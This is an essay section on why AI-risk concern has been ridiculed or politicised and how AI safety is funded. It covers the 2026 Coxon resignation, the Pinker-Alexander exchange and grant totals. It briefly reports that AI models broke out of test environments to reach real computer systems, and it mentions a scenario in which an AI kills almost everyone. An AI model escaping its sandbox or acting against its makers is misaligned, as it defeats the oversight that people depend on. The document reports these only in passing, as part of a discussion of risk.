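People sometimes laugh at warnings about AI too, but supporters of AI safety cannot repeat Morrison and Chapman's calculation with the same confidence. Astronomers can count craters on the Moon, but AI catastrophes and engineered pandemics have left no such record, so any replacement for the 1/500,000 figure has to come largely from judgement. An asteroid's orbit also stays predictable for decades, while AI companies keep releasing new systems that researchers must study afresh.

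No industry profits from asteroids, so no company stood to lose sales if the government did more about them. Weapons laboratories and astronomers had something to gain from asteroid work, and they wanted the government to do more. This lack of industry opposition may partly explain why some Republicans in Congress worried about asteroids but not climate change, a contrast that Pacific Standard's *Some Republicans in Congress Are Worried About Asteroids Crashing Into Earth* presented as puzzling. By contrast, AI companies earn money from the technology that safety rules would restrict, and laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens may resist limits on their research.

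Asteroid researchers also agree on the remedy: find the object early and push it off course. NASA has tested deflection on a real asteroid. AI safety researchers disagree about which methods would keep a very capable system under control, and they cannot safely rehearse the catastrophe they want to prevent. Biosecurity is closer to the asteroid case because screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment are definite tasks, although no single measure would stop every pathogen. Even with a measurable risk and an agreed remedy, NASA had by 2025 found only half as many 140-metre objects as Congress had wanted by 2020. AI safety and biosecurity could therefore become entirely respectable and still be short of money.

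## Ridicule, respectability and political identity in AI risk

Politicians laughed at warnings about asteroids, but few of them had anything against astronomers. Critics of AI risk have also attacked the people giving the warnings, calling them cranks, cultists, corporate salesmen and, more recently, un-American. Someone who finds the danger plausible may avoid the subject just so that others don't see them as one of these people.

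Some of this criticism is ridicule and some is argument. An argument gives a reason to think the danger is small or a remedy will fail, and the reason is equally good whoever gives it. Ridicule makes a belief embarrassing without giving a reason to drop it. Facts about the speaker fall somewhere in between, because we should trust people less if they profit from a claim or know little about the subject, but the claim could still be true.

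### The 2010 public relations dispute

An early complaint came from inside the small community that worried about AI. In the LessWrong post *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a graduate student in mathematics argued that the cause's best-known advocates were driving away the people it needed. He wished many of the clever people he had met would take existential risk more seriously, but most of those who had heard of Eliezer Yudkowsky did not find him credible. Yudkowsky had said, for example, that if a meteorite hit him, one colleague would take responsibility "for seeing the planet through to safety" and another would have the job of recognising any new Yudkowsky who showed up.

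The student thought such remarks did damage in two ways. Listeners who disbelieve one claim become suspicious of everything else the speaker supports, including existential risk reduction. Other people, who may have no objection themselves, then avoid the subject so they won't be associated with it. Both could happen even if the original claim were true. He concluded that donations to Yudkowsky's organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, probably increased existential risk, and suggested that donors withhold money until its staff took more care. Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote the cost-benefit case for government spending on prevention, thought the institute had done the cause's reputation some harm but more good.

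According to the student, who admitted he might have misunderstood, the institute's Michael Vassar thought anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth recruiting. But judging a strange idea partly by the speaker's other statements is a sensible shortcut for a busy scientist.

One newcomer replied that the student had, if anything, understated the problem. Yudkowsky and others had convinced this reader that the risks from new technology deserved much more attention. But a recent row, after which Roko (who had written about the altruist's burden) left the site, looked so much like "some loony cult thing" that the reader wondered whether to keep commenting there. First-hand reports like this one, from someone who accepted the argument but disliked the association, are rare. Two other commenters checked LessWrong against the same published lists of cult characteristics and disagreed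 about whether it was probably a cult.

The student soon had similar trouble with his own message. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, he listed his mistakes. He had started posting during the institute's annual conference, when its staff were too busy to answer, and had criticised them without mentioning anything he admired. He had also made personal remarks about Yudkowsky and had not shown a draft to anyone at the institute. Some readers took him for an enemy and stopped considering what he said. He later learned from talking to Shulman that he had misunderstood some of the institute's work.

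In 2014 he added a note to the original post saying that he still thought his concerns were legitimate, but that they had mattered less than he believed at the time and no longer applied to the institute. Neither he nor his critics had counted how many people the institute's manner put off or attracted. Open Philanthropy's later survey suggests that it did both.

### Weirdness points and overpopulation on Mars

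In a 2014 LessWrong post, Peter Hurford, now known as Peter Wildeford, argued that people have a limited number of "weirdness points" and should spend them carefully. Someone who asks friends to give half their income to AI research, stop eating meat, arrange to have their bodies frozen and support open borders will probably persuade them of nothing, but might succeed by asking for only one of these. He also suggested dressing conventionally and keeping causes more separate, so that a person could support one without seeming to endorse the rest.

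The budget is only a metaphor, and he did not measure it. Unrelated oddities plausibly make a speaker less persuasive, and advocates can give those up without hurting the cause. But AI risk was one of the strange ideas, and its advocates could not drop that one without changing the subject. They could talk about milder problems, but these often have different solutions. For example, a company worried about a misbehaving recommendation system can go back to showing posts in date order, but that would not help with a system capable of resisting its makers.

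In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The joke implied that nobody can do useful work on a problem so far in the future. Stuart Russell replied in *Human Compatible* that a better comparison would be planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. They disagreed about how soon the danger might arrive and how long it would take to prepare, and Ng's position has become less convincing because AI has advanced so quickly.

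A student choosing a research topic in 2015 could also have learned from the joke that a leader of their field found the subject funny. Even a student who agreed with Russell would then have had a reason to avoid the subject, because they would need senior researchers to hire them and review their papers.

### FTX and the 2023 statement

Effective altruism gave AI risk money and staff, but the association became a liability when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) writes that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the movement's "standard bearer". His conviction for fraud damaged the movement's reputation.

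Bankman-Fried's fraud is irrelevant to whether AI is dangerous, but more relevant to whether the movement's leaders, who had trusted him, are good judges of people and risks. Some critics also had a point about expected value. In a 2022 interview, Bankman-Fried was willing in principle to keep taking a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, because 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, but the chance that the world survives ten rounds is 0.51^10, or about 1 in 840. People who want to prevent extinction should be able to explain why their own use of expected value does not commit them to taking such bets.

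The damage does not seem to have reached the British public, who showed no particular dislike of effective altruism in Rethink Priorities' test two years later. This may be because few people had heard of Bankman-Fried's connection to the movement.

Meanwhile, concern about AI risk was becoming more respectable. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

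The organisers of the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to make it widely known how many experts shared this concern. They were therefore trying to remove a social barrier as well as to persuade. Once the statement was published, a civil servant or doctoral student who mentioned extinction could point out that some of the most eminent people in AI were also concerned about it. The statement didn't mention effective altruism or longtermism, so people could sign it without identifying with either.

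Signatures from famous people are only modest evidence about the danger, because knowing how to build AI systems does not make someone good at predicting their effects on the world. Signatures from company heads also raised a new suspicion, that the industry was advertising its own power. Earlier, when the main advocates were outsiders, critics could dismiss them as cranks.

As AI risk became a more respectable subject, the names for work on it became less precise. According to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, people worried about extinction first called their work "AI safety", then switched to "AI alignment" when groups with smaller concerns adopted the first name. When others adopted the second name too, Yudkowsky coined "AI Notkilleveryoneism". People with milder concerns are unlikely to adopt that name, but a cautious professor would probably also avoid using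 it in a grant application.

### Whether to sound worried

Advocates still had to decide how plainly to speak. The case for caution is that advisers who talk about extinction at a first meeting may not get a second one, but can build trust by starting with cyberattacks and raising larger dangers later. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argued that this often backfires because listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and treat it as shameful. He wrote that listeners are more likely to regard the danger as serious and widely recognised if the speaker seems to.

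He described a dinner at which he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really thought. The boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official answered that his or her own worries were "much bigger than that" and included superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. In Soares's description, it more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares thought the bill had failed to communicate the danger, because politicians such as Ted Cruz and J. D. Vance discussed AI regulation as a threat to a normal young industry. He also thought the modest demands looked suspicious, since people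 who expected everyone to die would probably ask for more than annual reports. He accepted that the outcome fitted both views.

His other evidence was the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most of the people working in AI and most of the elected officials they approached declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately would do so publicly. This suggests that bluntness could win people over in 2025, but that some of them still thought it too risky to say so publicly.

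Several readers accepted part of the argument. One pointed out that people can speak without embarrassment about a milder belief, for example that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Another warned that treating a disputed claim as obvious makes listeners wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. Soares replied that he wanted people to name the problem that actually worried them, not to pretend. He also distinguished courage from arrogance and thought people could be both blunt and polite.

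Researchers could test his main claim fairly easily by having actors deliver the same warning hesitantly to some audiences and confidently to others. The message tests described earlier compared different wordings, so they can't show whether a speaker's embarrassment matters.

### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a rival to go faster if they stopped.

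His colleagues' response was more unusual than the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) reported that several current and former employees had given similar warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software developer's blog.

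Coxon also claimed that executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If so, embarrassment affects even people who run AI companies. Some commentators called what followed a preference cascade, in which people who have hidden an opinion reveal it once others do. The theory fits the replies, but many of these opinions were already public. Amodei had signed the 2023 statement, and many employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* two months before Coxon resigned.

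The resignation got more attention than earlier ones. By September 13, Coxon's post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's when he left OpenAI over safety in 2024. The blogger thought the colleagues' agreement made the difference. But VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that OpenAI's leaders had given their own warning only days earlier. That summer, both companies had also disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems.

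Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. Coxon denied that his post was a "marketing stunt", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, found that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares, though he still had equity in OpenAI. Giving up money is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that his claims are correct.

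Coxon told Mills that the word "doom" was "kind of silly", but in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) he compared AI development to *Terminator*, a film critics often use to mock people who warn about AI. He also said he was leaving the industry altogether, so his resignation took a researcher from the companies without in itself adding one to safety research. Hubinger stayed in his job. Public agreement among colleagues may make it easier to voice concern without leading anyone to change jobs.

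### Pinker and Alexander

By 2023, the psychologist Steven Pinker had been mocking and arguing against predictions of AI catastrophe for years. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes him joking that effective altruists had "jumped the shark" when they went from preventing malaria to filling the galaxy with simulated minds. In the same passage, he also argued that they reach their conclusions by stringing together doubtful assumptions.

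The argument has some force. If a catastrophe requires six independent steps, each with a 70% chance of happening, the chance of all six happening is only about 12% (0.7^6 ≈ 0.12). But a 12% chance of extinction would still be alarming. The calculation would also understate the danger if the steps tended to happen together or if other routes led to the same disaster.

On September 20, 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, saying that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". He also accused Pinker of repeating or promoting claims that people who fear AI do so because they are men, that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy, and that others should laugh them out of the room. Whether or not Pinker promoted them, none of these claims is a reason to think AI is safe.

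In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined a debate because he thought such contests reward clever put-downs. He apologised for any unintended offence and praised Alexander's integrity, but called most of the disaster scenarios preposterous, starting with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. He insisted that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. That distinction matters when deciding who is right, but it may not protect reputations, since colleagues will probably think less of a scientist who devotes a career to an idea regarded as preposterous.

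Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and admitted that he would have enjoyed watching him squirm on a stage. Pinker had argued that it is a mistake to treat intelligence as a single quantity that could keep rising beyond the human level, because every system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replied that each generation of OpenAI's models had been more capable than the last across very different tasks, from translation to political forecasting. In 2022 the two had disagreed about whether larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add two trophies and one trophy, and larger models soon did.

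Pinker's doubts about AI progress have therefore held up poorly. That progress does not refute his other argument, that any system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. The need for observation and experiment could limit how quickly even a very intelligent system could act, but that might not be enough to keep us safe.

In November, Pinker (2026) replied at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opened with the passage from *AI 2027*, by Alexander and his co-authors, in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. He then remarked that 2027, which they had considered the most likely year, was about six weeks away. This is funny but misleading, because 2027 was their most likely year for the arrival of superhuman AI, and the passage sets the killing in mid-2030.

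Pinker also called Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, which ranged from one in five to one in three, "moods with decimal points". Robbins (2026) awarded Pinker a point for that in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical letter in Rand's voice. The criticism is fair, since nobody has the data to calculate such a figure, but a rough estimate can be too low as easily as too high. Robbins also noticed that the two men agreed that AI was dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. Readers who saw only the insults might have missed this agreement.

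### Whether the industry invented the danger

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, complained that journalists had hardly questioned Coxon and Hubinger because they assumed that the people who build AI understand it best. In his view, the industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else, drawing on old tales about intelligent machines and presenting its engineers as geniuses whose work is too advanced for outsiders to judge. He says the industry also treats technical progress as inevitable, which leaves the public with little to decide.

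Parts of this argument are good. Engineers are not automatically experts on how institutions or governments will respond to their products, and a reporter who responds to a forecast of extinction only with amazement does little to test it. But Ball's account is about where the story came from, which doesn't settle whether it is true, since a company can repeat a true warning for selfish reasons.

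A week later, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) attacked a cruder version of the theory, in which companies exaggerate the danger to raise their share prices or keep out competitors. Alexander pointed out that Amodei had discussed the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity back in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He also cited a 2024 survey led by Grace in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

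This is strong evidence against a deliberate plot. It is weaker evidence against Ball's view that the industry's leaders have come to believe their own myth, because their early concern could be sincere on that view too. The academics' concern is harder for Ball to explain, although they may have absorbed the same stories, and the survey may have attracted people who were already worried.

Someone who accepts Ball's argument may avoid AI safety so as not to help the industry. But they would need another reason to avoid organisations that take no money from AI companies, or to oppose laws that the companies dislike.

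### Attacks from the American right

Within a week of Coxon's resignation, AI risk had become a partisan issue. A Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and on September 14 President Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax", Scribner reported. Trump's adviser David Sacks described groups linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for rules that would weaken the United States. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", according to Forlini. Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

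The administration argued that slowing AI development would let China get ahead. This is a serious objection to a pause that binds only American companies, but not to technical safety research, and it does not reduce the danger. The slogan about Americanism omits this argument and turns a policy dispute into a question of loyalty. Sacks's phrase also suggests that money explains the warnings, a claim that can be partly checked against grant records.

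For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts attacking AI safety and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult", some linked AI safety to the "woke left", and others argued that existing liability laws made new regulation unnecessary. Only the last is an argument about policy. All nine lines of attack became more common immediately after Coxon's resignation. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, but others had no known ties, and a few belonged to left-wing critics who thought the industry was exaggerating the danger.

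Johnston is a critic of the industry and chose accounts he had already identified as part of the backlash, so the figures can't show how typical those accounts were. The timing does not prove coordination, because everyone was reacting to the same news. He acknowledged that well-funded groups were also campaigning on the other side.

The attacks do not seem to have reassured the public. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But a poll of the public cannot measure whether Republican congressional aides or Pentagon engineers have become more reluctant to be seen at AI safety meetings, and they have more to lose from the association than the average voter. Few of them would have felt comfortable in effective altruism anyway, because few of its members lean right.

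### Criticism from the left

While some conservatives call AI safety a left-wing project, some critics on the left trace it to eugenics. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres popularised the label "TESCREAL", an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of several of these movements hope technology will greatly improve or replace the human body and spread intelligent life through space. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argued that the seven movements share members and ideas, inherit some of the attitudes of twentieth-century eugenicists, and help explain why companies are trying to build AGI.

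Gebru and Torres also argue that AGI is inherently unsafe because nobody can specify everything it is supposed to do or, therefore, test it properly. They would prefer systems built for narrow, well-defined tasks. Many people who fear extinction would agree, so on this point Gebru and Torres are closer to Soares than to the companies.

The historical claim is a reason to examine what longtermists value and whom their plans might harm, but it is a poor guide to what any particular person believes. The label "TESCREAL" covers both people who want to build superintelligence quickly and people who want to ban it, and someone can work on pandemic prevention without holding any of the seven views. A critic who uses the label as a complete answer to a claim about AI dismisses the people making the claim without addressing it, much like a critic who calls them a "doomer cult".

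The division between these critics and people worried about extinction was already hardening in 2023. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described reactions to the open letter calling for a pause as signs of a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between people concerned with AI's existing social harms and people concerned with future risks. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that most people can worry about both. But a young researcher who has come to see the other group as opponents may never apply to work with them, even on problems that interest both, such as making companies disclose how their systems behave.

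### Pressure to conform inside the field

People who work on existential risk can also penalise each other for their opinions. When Cremer and Kemp published *Democratising Risk* in 2021, Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors because of the paper. She said some colleagues had urged them not to publish, fearing that effective altruist funders would stop supporting the pair or their institutions, or that the paper would upset the scholars it criticised. Others had encouraged them and commented on drafts, but she did not think the community had lived up to its reputation for welcoming criticism.

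Readers cannot check most of this, because Cremer did not name the people involved. Some of them may have thought the paper was weak, and advising a colleague not to publish a weak paper is normal. But fear of losing a grant could silence critics even if no funder would have punished criticism, and Cremer and Kemp partly addressed this problem in their proposals. They wanted the field to have more varied funding and ways of thinking, so that a few people's moral views would not decide what counted as an existential risk.

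FTX's collapse a year later strengthened the complaint by showing how much the movement had depended on one donor whom few members had publicly questioned. The collapse did not show that Cremer and Kemp were right about longtermism or the definition of existential risk. A researcher could reject their philosophy and still want critics to have secure funding.

The same pressure could affect recruitment. Someone who agrees with Cremer and Kemp might hide that view when applying for a first grant, or not apply at all.

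## What the records of grants and jobs show

Cremer's colleagues had reason to worry about offending a funder, because a critic who loses one grant in this field has few other places to apply. Grant records show how few funders there are and help test some of the explanations for reluctance, but they are less precise than they look. Funders disagree about what counts as AI safety and often announce money long before they pay it. Some also fund organisations that make their own grants, so adding up grants carelessly can count the same dollar twice.

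### How much money and how many people

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. That total must exclude the $30 million that Open Philanthropy granted to OpenAI that year, because even a third of that three-year grant would exceed it. By 2026, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, expected to commit over a hundred times the $9 million total in a year. The first row of the table comes from Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, and the others from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

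| Period | Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety |
|---|---|
| 2016 to 2023, in total | $330 million |
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| August 2026 alone | $352 million |
| All of 2026 (expected) | over $1 billion |

Even these figures are uncertain. 80,000 Hours puts the 2025 amount at over $400 million. Coefficient Giving's own figure covers technical research, security and building up the field, so the higher figure from 80,000 Hours may include policy grants.

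All funders together reportedly gave about $1 billion in 2025, which would put the share from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, between 35% and 40%. For the field's whole history up to mid-2026, 80,000 Hours' best guess is a total of under $5 billion, which is only a rough upper limit. Coefficient Giving had committed about $850 million by the end of 2025.

Spending on biosecurity is harder to add up, because governments also pay for disease surveillance and safer laboratories for ordinary public health reasons. Coefficient Giving says it has increased its biosecurity grants too.

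The number of people is also an estimate. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) says that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI, far fewer than work on climate change. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, the field is about 3% as large as the group of published AI researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues emailed, and it includes some policy analysts and managers who have never published a paper on AI. The count depends heavily on which work is included. Testing a commercial model for dangerous behaviour probably counts, but stopping the same model from insulting customers probably doesn't.

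Concern also seems to be more common than the work itself. *Pacing the Frontier* was signed by 1,171 employees of AI companies. That would be more than a third as many people as the 3,000 doing the work anywhere, though the two groups overlap.

### How one funder came to dominate

The sector grew out of a subculture, and large foundations came later. Campos and Schiff trace it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to speed up the development of AGI. The institute turned to the dangers in 2005, after its staff realised that a superintelligence could harm or even wipe out humanity. By then Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. A small group of private donors paid for the early work. The lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute was the investor Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor after Yudkowsky introduced him to its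 founders. Thiel was therefore an early funder of both people worried about AGI and people trying to build it.

Larger donations began in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy started its AI programme the next year and quickly became the main grantmaker. It funded fellowships, conferences, academic research and the two older institutes.

Early funders had to back people without the usual credentials, because no university taught AI safety and nobody had a track record in it. A funder in that position will probably rely on acquaintances and their recommendations, which may help explain why Open Philanthropy's survey found that personal contacts and a few universities had so much influence.

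It is also very hard to tell whether the grants worked. Campos and Schiff contrast this with environmental work, where a donor can measure water quality or carbon emissions. Nobody can observe an extinction that was prevented, and even a good result might have happened without the grant. People argue most about the $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say it helped the company succeed and so accelerated a dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over the company's attention to safety.

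Someone who followed that argument could accept every claim about the danger and still decline to donate because the money might make things worse. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation at the centre of the field, closed one of its main programmes because of similar doubts. This reluctance is a judgement about tractability and has little to do with fear or embarrassment.

### Whether money explains the alarm

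Critics of AI safety see the grants as evidence of a well-funded campaign. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. According to Fortune (2025), she traced much of their money to four people: Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. She put their spending at more than $1 billion.

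In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt gave a new total of about $2.9 billion, which combines past grants with transfers and projections. Money transferred from one funder to another can appear again when the second funder spends it, and projected money may never arrive. The $1.9 billion difference between her two totals therefore doesn't mean that donors gave that much more in a year.

David Sacks cited her earlier research to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured. The grants did have effects. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously. The spending created a pipeline of people who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Without this money, officials would probably have heard much less about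 extinction.

The funding is less likely to explain what the public thinks, since most of it was spent on reaching elites. All the videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. A single paid collaboration got 1.6 million, but advocates had only recently begun paying for attention in this way. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were also worried about existential risk years before much money was available for working on it.

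A report from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, gave a far larger figure. The *New York Post* used it to say that a network around Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion and had $37.8 billion more in public pledges. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the newspaper's account "deceptive". The $5.9 billion is more than 80,000 Hours thinks all donors have ever given to AI safety. It is much closer to the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given to all causes, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Some of the $5.9 billion may therefore have gone to causes other than AI safety, such as malaria nets.

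People in the field read the same records as evidence of neglect. Shulman and Thornley's package of government measures would cost $40 billion a year if it used its full $400 billion over a decade, and a billion dollars a year is 2.5% of that. By 80,000 Hours' estimate, all the philanthropic money AI safety has ever received is less than about a third of 1% of Anthropic's stock market value.

Both readings are right about the sums, which are large for an advocacy campaign but small for an attempt to keep an entire technology safe. Their size does not show whether more money would help. 80,000 Hours also has an interest in the answer because, according to a disclosure in the article on grantmaking, Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

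### What the same donors give to global health

Moskovitz and Tuna have heard the case for existential risk work in more detail than almost anyone, so their other giving is informative. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment for that year to $1 billion for programmes recommended by GiveWell. *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (GiveWell, 2026) puts GiveWell's total grants for 2025, from all donors, at $418 million. On November 30 Coefficient Giving committed a further $3.5 billion, with $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over two years (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Its commitments for 2026 to 2028 total $4.5 billion.

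The leading funder of work on AI risk thus expects to commit roughly as much to global health as to AI in 2026. (The two billions would use up the whole $2 billion it expects to give away this year, leaving nothing for biosecurity or animal welfare. One figure may count promises and another payments.)

The increase comes mainly from the couple's wish to give their money away faster. Coefficient Giving also expects many new donors to global health soon, so it wants to fund the cheapest ways of saving lives before others do, and to give charities time to hire staff and expand. Reid does not argue that malaria matters more than extinction, and neither scope insensitivity nor ridicule explains this split well.

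Global health charities can also say fairly precisely what they will do with the money. Malaria Consortium recently received $62.6 million to distribute more than 16 million insecticide-treated nets in Nigeria, protecting over 27 million people at about $2.30 per person. According to 80,000 Hours, AI safety grantmakers rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. A donor who wants to know what a gift achieved will find the nets more satisfying, even if they suspect an AI safety grant has higher expected value.

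Reid expects GiveWell to keep finding far more good programmes than it can pay for, despite the billions in new funding. An ordinary donor might conclude that another $1,000 would be more useful at GiveWell than in a field whose main funder is struggling to spend its budget.

### A funder that left without being laughed at

Nuclear risk receives relatively little philanthropic money, even though people don't ridicule concern about nuclear war and governments have employed people to think about it for eighty years. Philanthropic spending on nuclear risk was roughly $30 million to $50 million a year, according to estimates from the early 2020s, while Coefficient Giving committed at least seven times that to AI safety in one month. This suggests that ridicule is not the main thing keeping donors away from existential risk.

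The MacArthur Foundation was the largest private funder of nuclear policy work when it announced in 2021 that it would stop. It had made the subject one of its "big bets" in 2015, aiming to reduce the world's stocks of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium. A review it commissioned found no clear route to that goal. The foundation made a last round of grants to help organisations adjust, and ended the programme in 2023.

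On this account, MacArthur withdrew because it doubted that its money would bring about the change it wanted, not because it doubted the danger. That makes the withdrawal a reasoned decision, whether or not it was wise. One could object that MacArthur's goal was unusually ambitious, and that keeping experts employed has some value even when governments aren't listening, because they may listen later. MacArthur's stated reasons may also be incomplete. But the case shows that a respectable cause can lose its biggest supporter for reasons that a change in public attitudes would not fix.

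### What the Anthropic flotation may change

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. A month earlier, the company had promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. At that valuation, the stake would be worth $75 billion, which is fifteen times the most that 80,000 Hours estimates donors have given to AI safety so far.

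Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic's co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their equity, and that the company matched donations from early employees at three to one. An early employee who gave $1 million could therefore send $4 million to charity. The nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI holds a 26% stake in it, worth about $130 billion.

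Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, assuming both companies list their shares, TNW reported. He compared that sum to four or five Gates Foundations. Nan Ransohoff, cited by 80,000 Hours, separately estimates giving by Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation at $37 billion to $100 billion a year. AI safety would receive about $5 billion a year if it got 14% of the low estimate or 5% of the high one.

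It may get less, because Anthropic says that its safety research will continue inside the company and that the fund is for other kinds of giving, such as helping with AI's effects on jobs. The founders and staff can give to any cause they like.

The windfall would also reveal little about how rich people in general feel about existential risk. Amodei and Jared Kaplan, another founder, discussed which charitable causes do the most good when they were doctoral students. The flotation has enriched some people who were already interested in such questions, and it has not required anyone else to overcome fear or embarrassment.

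It has brought the donors some unfriendly attention. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, publicised a 2010 blog post in which Amodei wrote that an adult's death is perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. Budowich listed this among what he considered the "insane beliefs" about charitable giving held by people at Anthropic. Health economists routinely debate such comparisons, but a wealthy person who saw the reaction might prefer to give to a hospital and avoid having to explain the choice.

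Money from AI companies creates another difficulty, because it is most likely to disappear when AI does badly. Chen asked what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years, which would reduce Anthropic's $75 billion stake to $15 billion. Chen suspected that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have much of their wealth invested in AI. One commenter cited a 10% estimate for the chance of such a crash and would have guessed higher. Another thought the loss might not matter much, since money for AI safety could be less useful if AI had stalled.

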